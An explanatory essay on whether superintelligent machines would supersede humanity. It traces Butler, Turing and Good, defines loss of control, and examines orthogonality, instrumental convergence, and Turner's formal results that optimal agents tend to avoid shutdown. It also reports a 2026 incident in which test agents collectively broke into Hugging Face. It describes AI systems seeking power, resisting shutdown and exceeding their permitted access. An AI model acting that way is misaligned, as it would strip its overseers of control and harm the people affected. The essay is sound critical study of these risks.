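# Whether machines more intelligent than people would supersede humanity, and whether their development can be steered toward wise outcomes

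## What it would mean for machines to surpass and supersede people

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all kinds of thinking. None exists as of late 2026, but people have argued for more than a century and a half about what would happen if machines surpassed them. Some argue that machines able to reflect on themselves and deal skilfully with other minds would surpass people in every kind of thinking and, being so superior, would take humanity's place. Others argue that people can direct the outcome toward wise ends, because people decide whether to build such machines, what they are for and what they value.

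The dispute has recently become more practical. The best AI systems of 2026 do better than most specialists on some written tests, and companies run them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents from the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill in July, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

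### From Butler to Good

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, so the watch may one day drive the large clock to extinction. In time, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would survive, and probably live better than before, because the machines would still need them for repair and reproduction and so would have reason to treat them kindly.

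Butler called this upshot "simply a question of time", and then proposed that people destroy every machine at once. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the forecast. He seems to have seen the difficulty, or to have made a joke of it, since he replied that if anyone objects that destroying the machines is impossible, then the servitude has already begun.

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. *Mocking AI Panic* reports that he thought such machines were a remote prospect, but that if they arrived at all, they would probably do so within a thousand years, and he expected them "to take control" when they did. Another remark from 1951, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, is more guarded and allows for machines that surpass people without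 superseding them. Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting their power at strategic moments, Turing thought that the species would "feel greatly humbled".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war, supplied the mechanism that most later writers use. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he foresaw an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. He developed the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design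 a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote this passage tend to drop the proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends the quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). The omission matters because the proviso makes the good outcome conditional. The proviso is also nearly circular, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, so they must be able to trust its advice before they have the control that would make trusting it safe.

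Good saw both promise and danger in an ultraintelligent machine. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". It might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the race redundant. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

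### What machines would have to surpass

Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, which requires more than fast calculation. Cultural psychology offers one useful way to divide these activities. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes analytic from holistic thought. Analytic thought means detaching an object from its context, using its attributes to assign it to a category, and applying rules about the category to explain and predict what the object does. It relies partly on formal logic and avoids contradiction. Holistic thought means attending to the whole field and explaining events by the relations between an object and that field. It involves drawing on experience more than on abstract logic, expecting change, and looking for a middle way between conflicting propositions.

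In their historical examples, Aristotle explained a stone's fall by a property of the stone, "gravity", and the floating of wood by a property of the wood, "levity", while Chinese thinkers looked to a field of forces and knew the correct explanation of the tides. Surgery came early in the West because an analytic mind naturally thinks that one part of the body has gone wrong, whereas Chinese medicine taught that health lies in a balance of forces throughout the body. Neither way of thinking is better at everything. Chinese algebra and arithmetic advanced a good deal, but Chinese geometry made little progress because geometry needs proof and the notion of contradiction. Some Greeks, however, rejected zero because non-being seemed to them self-contradictory.

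Nisbett and colleagues described tendencies among East Asians and Westerners, and did not test machines. Their distinction still helps, because it gives a reason not to infer superiority in thought as a whole from skill at logic or chess. It would also be hasty to assume that machines must be analytic. Good expected his machine to combine an artificial neural network, which would learn from experience much as a child does, with an ordinary computer for the operations that are easier to formalise. He thought people had the advantage in imagination, at least in the chess of his day, but remarked that much of this imagination can be reduced to routine.

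The argument that machines would take humanity's place also involves two further abilities, self-reflection and social ability. *Self-reflection* is a system's ability to represent, assess and revise its own states, reasoning and aims. It includes metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, such as knowing when one may be wrong. Good's intelligence explosion depends on practical self-reflection, since a machine that improves its own design has to find out where the design falls short. This does not require conscious experience. Chalmers likewise defines intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument, reasoning that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. *Social ability* is skill in reading, predicting, influencing and cooperating with other minds, and it can be used to teach people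 or to swindle them.

Saying that machines surpass people also assumes that their intelligence can be compared. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and he concedes that this definition needs a common measure, which a critic may deny exists. A machine might far exceed people in analytic thinking but lag behind them in holistic thinking. It would then have surpassed them in only one respect, and the consequences would depend on which kind of thinking mattered in the particular case.

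These abilities don't determine what a machine will do with them. *Alignment* is the task of making a system's aims and conduct match what its makers, or people at large, intend or value. Good's 1959 advice is an early statement of this task. The definition leaves open whose intentions count, and a machine perfectly aligned with one company or government might be very bad for everyone else.

### Three senses of "supersede"

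Machines would supersede humanity if they took its place, which could happen in at least three ways. In *extinction*, no people remain. In *loss of control*, people survive but can no longer set or correct the course of their societies. In a *deliberate handover*, people choose to give machines the deciding role, perhaps because they believe machines ought to inherit it, a view called succession. The domesticated humanity Butler describes has lost control but is otherwise comfortable. Good's 1959 paper describes the beginnings of a handover, in which people pass all problems in science and technology to machines and stop working. As long as people can revoke that arrangement, however, they have only delegated the work, and machines have not yet superseded them.

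Loss of control is the least clear of the three. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who discuss it at length seldom define control. Many of the definitions they survey concern control over the AI, and describe loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain a system or the system operating outside human control. Chin and colleagues instead start from what people want to achieve. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry.

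They hold that control in this sense has four requirements and can fail at any of them. To illustrate, a government that wants to keep food affordable must be able to choose that goal and revise it later. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so that it notices a rise in prices, settles on a response and acts. It needs what cyberneticians call requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with disturbances such as a failed harvest or a closed port. Finally, the goals of its various agencies must not conflict too much.

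People can lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption alone may break the control loop. Control also comes in degrees, exists at different levels, and always belongs to somebody in particular. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. That seems right on their definition, but the definition is broad enough to cover both a minor failure and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. They cite Stix and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed sorting cases by severity and persistence. Only a severe and lasting loss of control, at the level where humanity sets its own course, would amount to supersession. A smaller incident is evidence for supersession only if there is some reason to think that such incidents grow or accumulate.

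Whether a handover is deliberate also depends on who holds control. If a few companies or governments chose to give machines the deciding role, everyone else would lose control without having chosen to.

### The argument in steps

The case that machines will necessarily supersede people can be laid out as follows.

1. Machines can come to surpass people in every kind of thinking, analytic and holistic.
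2. Machines so superior gain the power to decide what happens.
3. They use that power in ways that displace people.
4. Nobody can prevent any of this.

Therefore machines will supersede people.

Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from treating its separate steps as one. Machines could think better than people without having power over them, as Turing's example of switching off the machine shows, so step 2 needs its own support. Step 3 concerns what the machines would aim at, and its defenders usually base it on two claims, the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation). Step 1 is only about what machines *can* do. Turning it into a forecast requires step 4, which has to rule out, among other things, a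 decision not to build them.

Which steps are required also depends on the sense of "supersede". If machines decide what happens and people cannot correct them, people have lost control by step 2, even if the machines are benevolent. Extinction requires a strong form of step 3. A voluntary handover requires neither step 3 nor step 4, because people have agreed to it when they could have refused.

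Chalmers makes even the first step conditional. He argues that there will be human-level AI, then AI beyond that level, then superintelligence, but he attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, whether a disaster such as nuclear war, disinclination, or active prevention. He does not think that considerations internal to artificial intelligence can rule these out. He therefore concludes that superintelligence will come unless a defeater intervenes. This is much weaker than saying that it must come, and it does not address steps 2 to 4.

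An outcome is *necessary* here if it happens however events go from now on, so an argument for necessity fails if even one of its steps can fail. Opponents of the argument sometimes make too much of this, because an outcome that is not necessary can still be *likely*. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, and that step 4 is now only that nobody *will* prevent the outcome. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At 80 per cent a step, it is about 41 per cent, and few people would accept even that risk to everyone alive. Nor would the failure of a step show that humanity is safe, since the same outcome may come about in other ways. In Butler's account, for example, people slide into dependence by tending machines that need never outwit them.

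An outcome is *steerable* if people can influence it by deciding what values machines have, which machines to build, and when. Nobody can steer a necessary outcome, but one that is likely if nobody acts may still be avoidable. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, start from Good's explosion and present their institute's work as an effort to reduce the risk of catastrophe from it, which makes sense only if the catastrophe is avoidable. An outcome can also be avoidable without being steerable, for example if every developer could stop but none could make the others stop. The second position, that people can direct the outcome toward wise ends, therefore has to establish more than that replacement is avoidable. It has to show that somebody can choose a better result and, in the terms of Chin and colleagues, reliably achieve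 it.

Replacement would not be good just because it was likely or inevitable. Butler thought people would probably be better off under the machines, but still called for war to the death against them.

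## The argument that machines could surpass people in every kind of thinking

Good's intelligence explosion starts from a machine that already outthinks every person. An argument that machines could surpass people in every kind of thinking has to explain how such a machine could arise and why its superiority would extend beyond calculation. *From Homo sapiens to Robo sapiens* (Ringel Raveh and Tamir, 2018) explains this mainly through social life. The paper uses ASI to mean artificial *social* intelligence, the attempt to build social skill into machines, whereas other writers often use it to mean artificial superintelligence. Confusing the two makes the paper's forecast seem much bolder than it is.

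### From single skills to an emergent intelligence

They conclude only that greater-than-human intelligence is possible. They begin with the history of AI, which they describe as advancing in steps, most recently because of deep neural networks (layers of simple connected units that learn patterns from large amounts of data). To show how far AI had advanced, they use a January 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey, which compared machines with people on individual abilities. It found that machines had reached human level at navigation and at recognising known patterns, but fell well short at understanding language, having new ideas and reading social cues. Machines usually could not tell, for example, whether a customer was upset about a hospital bill or a death in the family.

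Some of those grades are now out of date. The neuroscientist Poo (2026), in *The enchanted loom of artificial general intelligence*, reports that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have learned to use human language and have largely passed Turing's conversational test. He adds that they still lack selective long-term memory and recursive self-improvement, the ability that Good's explosion depends on. This fits a rise in steps, but it does not show that the steps continue past the human level.

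Ringel Raveh and Tamir expect two fields of research to supply what the narrow systems of 2018 lacked. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims at systems that understand themselves to a reasonable degree and can learn to solve problems their makers did not foresee. Some AGI designs build in a model of how minds work. In one, LIDA, many small processes compete for a shared workspace, and those that dominate it make up what the system is aware of. A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The other field is artificial social intelligence, whose researchers look for regularities in how people deal with one another, test them on large bodies of data, and try to build them into machines. A study of Twitter conversations confirmed that people adapt their style to the person they are talking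 to. One virtual receptionist follows a visitor's gaze and uses a hesitant "hmmm" to hold attention or gain time.

All this would yield machines that resemble people. To get beyond people, the October 2018 preprint turns to artificial life. In a 2004 paper, Ofria and Wilke discussed digital organisms, programs that copy themselves with random changes to their instructions. Organisms that solved a task reproduced faster, and the reward rose exponentially with the task's difficulty. Only lineages that could already solve simpler tasks went on to solve the hardest one. They reached it through different sets of simple functions, and sometimes lost one of these functions on the way. When the experimenters rewarded only the hardest task, no organism solved it.

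Ringel Raveh and Tamir then replace the organisms with intelligent agents. Suppose that each agent is close to human intelligence, that the agents can communicate, and that an experimenter rewards all of them whenever the group solves a task too hard for any one of them. The agents might evolve a protocol for solving it together by dividing the computation. The group's ability would then be one level above that of its members, and so above the human level, but not several levels above, because the organisms never skipped stages. Ringel Raveh and Tamir identify social communication as the driving force and draw on biology for support. Robin Dunbar argued in 1998 that the size of the human brain depends on the social interactions people need to survive. Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) traced the large brains of whales and dolphins mainly to the difficulty of coordinating an information-rich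 social life, and not to group size as such.

The preprint ends by presenting value alignment as the answer to people's fear of such machines. This reassurance seems at odds with its earlier remark that humanity may be "only a stepping stone on the path of the universe" toward greater complexity.

This argument gives some support to the possibility of machines more intelligent than people. Evolution had no foresight and still produced human intelligence, so Ringel Raveh and Tamir, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, see no reason why such a mechanism could not produce more powerful intelligences. The thought experiment adds less than it seems to, because hospitals and research communities already solve problems that defeat each of their members. A group of human-level agents that did the same would surpass a single person, but to surpass people it would have to beat human groups too,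 perhaps by being faster, larger or better coordinated. The digital organisms provide no evidence about whether it could.

The experiments also raise a difficulty for the claim that machines could surpass people in *every* kind of thinking. If lineages sometimes lose a simple ability on the way to a complex one, agents that evolved to solve one hard task may end up worse than people at something else. Someone must also score how well the agents do. Ofria and Wilke could do this because their problems were well defined, but Ringel Raveh and Tamir themselves stress that social intelligence has no goals fixed in advance and is extremely difficult to measure. Competition and cooperation among agents might supply the selection pressure without a scorer, as presumably happened among early humans, but then nobody would choose what the agents became good at.

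The appeal to emergence does not help much either. The authors hold that nobody could explain how the new intelligence arose, since a property that people can explain would not be emergent. Their argument therefore gives no way to predict which abilities would appear, or when.

In the December 2018 revision of *From Homo Sapiens to Robo Sapiens*, Ringel Raveh and Tamir make a weaker claim. They now review progress toward an intelligence that *equals* the human one, and they replace the digital organisms and the thought experiment with a discussion of the body. They still say in one sentence that they will discuss how AI might pass to a level of complexity above our own, but they have removed that discussion. The revision names an article in the journal *Information* as its peer-reviewed version, and the collection *AI and the Singularity* reprints that article.

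### From analytic to holistic thinking

Even an intelligence above the human level might excel only at analytic thinking. Holistic thinking, which involves social ability and self-reflection, seems further from what computers are known for.

The case for social ability is that the meaning of what people do depends on the situation. The social theorist G. H. Mead, on whom Ringel Raveh and Tamir draw, held that an individual's act has meaning within a larger social act involving others. A machine that has to predict people must therefore represent more than one person's attributes, including who knows what, what people expect of one another, and whether a remark was sarcastic. Ringel Raveh and Tamir also take up Carlos Perez's proposal to tie a system's ability to generalise to how well it anticipates and adjusts to changes of context. Conversation would be the most demanding case, since the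 other party may be deceiving or bargaining.

Self-reflection would also help a system recognize when a rule no longer applies, which the rule itself does not indicate. A system that monitors its own thinking can register surprise or confusion and treat it as a sign that it has framed the situation badly. Social life may produce this ability. On Mead's account, people become self-conscious by taking on the attitudes of their group, which leads them to see themselves as part of the situation. The December revision mentions a modest machine version, Blum and Liu's "consequence machine", which simulates a situation, observes itself in the simulation and then decides a moral dilemma.

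The two abilities could plausibly help in this way, but neither guarantees holistic thinking. In *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?*, Signorelli (2018) classifies cognition by whether a system is aware of what it is thinking about and whether it monitors its own thinking. He associates holistic information with awareness without monitoring, as when people give a quick, intuitive answer to a trick question and get it wrong. He associates monitoring with rational thinking, error detection and a sense of confidence. On that classification, self-reflection would strengthen analytic thinking. Perhaps it helps mainly by letting a thinker notice when to switch between analytic and holistic thinking.

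Social skill may also fall short. Zilberman (2026), in *AGI imagined*, distinguishes predicting what people do from taking part in a normative order. When people break a norm, a predictor goes by what they did, while a participant goes by what they should have done and accepts correction on that basis. He assumes that general intelligence will not emerge just by passing some threshold of complexity, and proposes socialising machines in stages, much as adults raise children, until they hold norms as their own instead of only complying outwardly. If he is right, agents that evolved under social pressure might predict people very well without being members of any society. But a good enough predictor could also predict which conduct people will criticise, so a machine may differ from a participant more in what it values than in what it can work out.

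Poo's two categories of intelligence don't correspond to the analytic and holistic styles of thinking that Nisbett and colleagues described. Poo divides intelligence by what it deals with, whereas the styles are ways of dealing with anything. His cognitive/analytical intelligence serves interaction with the external world, and includes perception, attention, memory, reasoning and language. His emotional/social intelligence, which he considers largely missing from existing systems, covers feeling, empathy, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want), social behaviour, self-consciousness and purposefulness. A doctor who takes in a patient's whole condition at a glance is thinking holistically with abilities that Poo calls analytical, and a negotiator who calculates from the rules of an auction what a rival will bid is thinking analytically about another mind. So a machine could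 gain the emotional/social intelligence that Poo finds missing and still be poor at holistic thinking, or it could think holistically about a forest or an economy without any empathy.

### What the argument assumes

In its strongest form, the argument that machines could surpass people in every kind of thinking needs at least these assumptions:

- Function suffices. To think better is to perform better, so a machine need not be conscious, or else consciousness comes with the right functions.
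- The material does not matter. Silicon, with a different body or none, can perform these functions quickly and cheaply enough to be useful.
- Every kind of thinking has some standard by which one can compare people with machines.
- Excellence in one kind of thinking does not rule out excellence in another.
- Machines will come close enough to human ability for cooperation or selection among them to carry them past it, and past human groups too.

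### Signorelli's paradox and the need for consciousness

Signorelli doubts that a machine could excel at everything and remain a computer. He defines human intelligence as the ability to use one's environment to keep one's autonomy and to reproduce, through a balance of rational and emotional processing. He would test a machine for it with moral dilemmas. In one, an emergency boat has one place left, and the machine must choose between a big, healthy young dog and an injured, sick old man. There are good reasons for either answer, so he would judge the machine by how it reaches its answer. Reaching it as people do takes self-reflection, empathy and a grasp of context, all of which he ties closely to consciousness.

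One can then reconstruct the paradox as follows. Emotion interferes with human reasoning and optimal decision-making. Signorelli cites research on cognitive fallacies and on how one brain system tends to become less active as another becomes more active. A machine that was conscious in the way people are would have emotions that interfere with its reasoning, so it would lose some of a computer's accuracy. Without such emotions, it would stay accurate but lack some of the human capabilities its makers wanted it to exceed. He concludes that computers will never completely exceed human capabilities, or that a machine that did so should no longer count as a computer.

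If the second alternative is true, most of the argument for superiority still holds, because it makes little difference to humanity whether the thing that surpasses it still counts as a computer. The first alternative leaves out that people suffer from the same interference. To surpass them, a machine need only reason better than they do while handling emotion at least as well, and a computer that lost half its speed at arithmetic would still be far faster than anyone alive. It could also leave the calculation to a separate program and consult the result, just as a person feeling strong emotion can still use a calculator.

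Signorelli might answer that the interference is useful, since he thinks emotions give people more possible actions and help them reach goals by routes that look inefficient. In his example, someone who wins a quarrel with a partner and keeps the relationship is more intelligent than someone who wins it but loses the partner. But if intelligence means balancing such goals well, nothing he says rules out a machine that balances them better than people do.

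Signorelli's evidence that such intelligence requires consciousness comes partly from patients in a vegetative state, who show no sign of planning or forming intentions. These abilities seem to appear only when signs of consciousness pass a threshold. This is evidence about human brains, and it falls well short of showing that anything that plans must be conscious. Signorelli allows that a machine quite unlike a brain could surpass some human abilities, and he mentions AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. Poo, by contrast, expects behaviour resembling that of conscious beings to emerge gradually as artificial networks grow more complex. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, which leaves open whether a machine that surpasses people experiences anything.

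### Whether thinking needs a body

A machine might also fall short because it lacks a body, an objection Ringel Raveh and Tamir take up in their revision. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1979 that AI researchers wrongly treated the mind as a manipulator of symbols, separate from the body. People mostly cope with the world without thinking about it, and someone climbing stairs who stops to think about the next step will probably fall. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson later argued that abstract concepts grow out of bodily ones, as when "to grasp" comes to mean "to understand". Poo likewise holds that only a physical system, such as a humanoid robot, could fully demonstrate emotional and social intelligence.

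Ringel Raveh and Tamir treat the body as a challenge for AI rather than proof that AI is impossible, which seems right. Robots have bodies, and Rodney Brooks built some that could wander and avoid obstacles with no internal representation of the world, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". Thinking may also depend on bodies less directly. Lakoff and Johnson look for their evidence in language, so a system that learns from enough text may pick up much of the structure that bodies gave to human concepts, without having a body itself. The language models in Poo's editorial have at least learned language this way. It is hard to say how much this second-hand knowledge leaves out, but a need for robots would delay machines in certain skills without limiting how far they could eventually progress.

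Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, makes the stronger claim that the material a system is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do well in real time. Many people expect silicon to reproduce human thought because, in theory, all computers above a certain threshold can perform the same computations, but Kelly points out that the theory assumes unlimited memory and time. He argues that only very human-like tissue could produce very human-like thought, and that having a child would be cheaper than building such a system. This is a good reason to expect machines to think differently from people, but not to expect them to think worse, and Kelly himself regards the difference as AI's chief asset.

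### Whether such a machine would be superhuman

Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman", which to her means "human, but more so". Nobody calls a cheetah or an aeroplane superhuman for being faster than a runner. Superman deserves the name because he also loves, grieves and doubts more deeply than people do. Today's AI, in her view, feels nothing and has no sense of its place in the world. In September 2023 she raised this objection with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people "on a vast array of tasks". Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform all the computations that a brain does.

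Bengio's questions don't fully answer Vallor's objection. She thinks computational theories of mind are mistaken or incomplete, but her objection would hold even if one of them were true, because a machine that could in principle have every human capacity may still lack most of them. A better reply is to drop the word "superhuman", since a machine could take people's place without being an improved human being in any way. Vallor agrees that it is dangerous to put powerful but unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure and defence systems.

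Her objection is stronger against the phrase "every kind of thinking". She argues that playing with a child is intelligent behaviour, but that anyone who treats it as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. If some activities have no standard of success apart from what they mean to the participants, machines cannot surpass people at them, and the claim must be limited to kinds of thinking that have a separate standard. Those include science, strategy and persuasion, which may be all that the later steps of the argument require. But they leave out much of what people value in their own minds, so machines' superiority in them would not show that humanity had lost its worth.

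### Whether intelligence has a scale

Kelly would reject the narrower claim too. He holds that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so specialised minds will outperform any mind built to do everything. He expects AIs to exceed people in many dimensions, but no single AI to do everything better. Similarly, he notes, machines as a class already beat people at physical feats such as running and lifting, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

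Machines and people can be compared without a single scale of intelligence. A machine surpasses people in every kind of thinking if it outperforms the best human at each ability, and checking this doesn't require adding the abilities up or weighing memory against tact. Kelly's point is still a valid objection to inferring superiority in all abilities from high scores in some, or to describing a machine as a certain distance above humanity in general.

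Trade-offs, the more serious part of his case, constrain a designer with fixed resources, but a machine can have far more memory and energy than a brain that has to fit inside a skull. A general machine might lose to a specialised one at every task and still beat every person at all of them. A single machine may not need to do everything if many specialised ones can work together, as Ringel Raveh and Tamir's agents do, though the machines would then also have to be good at coordinating.

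Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum. The calculators and search engines he cites are strong evidence for arithmetic and memory, but nobody knows where the limit lies for tact or practical judgement. He adds that thinking alone cannot solve most problems. Finding out how cells age, for example, takes experiments that can go no faster than the cells themselves. This limits how fast a superior thinker could gain knowledge or power, but it does not show that such a thinker is impossible. Kelly grants that he might be wrong, and calls a superhuman AI possible but highly unlikely. His arguments support a more modest expectation, that machines will far exceed people in some abilities long before they match them in others.

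## The argument that superior machines would take control

A machine could outthink people without having power over them. Those who expect a superintelligence to take control argue that a very capable agent has reason to do so whatever its goal is, and that people would then be unable to take control back. They seldom suppose that the agent would hate anyone.

### The comparison with gorillas

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with their forests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the same comparison. People gained this power over gorillas by being better at planning, learning and cooperating, not through strength or ill will. Machines that were better still at these things might gain the same power over people.

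Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls a version of the argument that compares people with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single person without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance may owe as much to culture and technology as to individual intelligence. Carlsmith gives most weight to the difference that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of the process that produces intelligent machines. He adds that this control may not be enough.

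The comparison is a good reason for caution because it shows that one species can come to depend on another's decisions. It cannot show what machines would decide, so for that the argument relies on two theses about goals.

### Different goals, the same means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith illustrates it with a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As the program becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing. It does not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

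The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith notes, crediting Chalmers, that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine need not be benevolent, but it gives no reason to expect a malevolent or indifferent one.

The other thesis, instrumental convergence, goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and a 2012 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom argues that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates. The most obvious is self-preservation, since "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as Russell put it in a remark quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). An agent that wants as many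 paperclips as possible also has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because the change would probably result in fewer paperclips. Resources, information, better thinking and open options are useful for nearly any goal. Tarsney observes that many if not all of these are forms of power. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

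Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's inference can fail. The fact that power would help an agent reach its goals does not imply that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To disempower humanity, an agent would have to care very little about what it was destroying, or care so much about something else that the destruction seemed worth it. Misalignment alone is not enough, since a machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless.

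Thorstad is right that the argument has to establish this, but the bank robbery example may make the task look harder than it is. A robber gains a limited sum, while a superintelligence might be able to gain nearly everything. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts little when an agent has to choose between modest kinds of power. Whether a fortune or an army is more useful, for example, depends on what the agent wants. It predicts more about the agents that worry people most, which have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power and could use it to achieve almost any goal.

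### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most uncompromising version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts an enormous number of internal numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. One result was a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy. The sweeteners would have been hard to predict from what evolution selected for. In their view, a superintelligence would likewise end up with preferences that its makers did not intend, and few of the futures it might prefer would have people in them. It would use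 the matter and energy that people need, and it would win any conflict over them. People could not learn from the first serious failure because nobody would survive it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain only about what would follow if somebody built a superintelligence by anything like present methods, and they want governments to halt its development everywhere.

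Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence, and he compares a machine that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine. He says that people cannot fully predict a system more intelligent than themselves, follow its explanations or verify that it will stay safe as it learns, and that any safeguard would have to work for as long as the system existed.

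### A small model of power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered agents that always take the best action under a given reward function, which assigns a number to every state the agent could be in. They then worked out which actions are best for most reward functions.

Suppose that an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, after which it can settle permanently in any one of three outcomes. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the journey to an outcome makes no difference. Let each of the four outcomes get its reward by an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution, which means that the chance of a tie is zero. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best with probability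 1/4, so

P(it is best to continue) = 3/4.

Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the outcomes. In 6 of them the 4 goes to shutdown, and in the other 18 it goes to an outcome that the agent can reach only by continuing. If *n* outcomes lie beyond shutdown, the probability that the best outcome is one of them is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 outcomes. The agent in this model avoids shutdown only because it must continue to reach most of the things it might value, not because it fears death or wants to rule.

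Turner and colleagues' theorem does not require the random draw. If one takes any reward function and forms every variant of it by swapping rewards between states, at least half of the variants make it optimal to avoid shutdown in the environments the theorem covers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise this to at least three-quarters for a toy environment with the same numbers as the example above. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for the player in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately.

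Power here means, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 1/2. One that can still choose among three outcomes can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, so staying on is power-seeking in this sense.

This does not show that machines would take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they caution that their results do not show that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad objects that an agent could put itself in the best position to reach its goals even when those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales.

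### Why a trained system is not a random draw

The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If the agent could settle in any of five states in Dreamland, and three outcomes lie outside it, then by the reasoning above the best outcome lies in Dreamland five times in eight. Designers could therefore make most agents settle there by adding enough harmless states.

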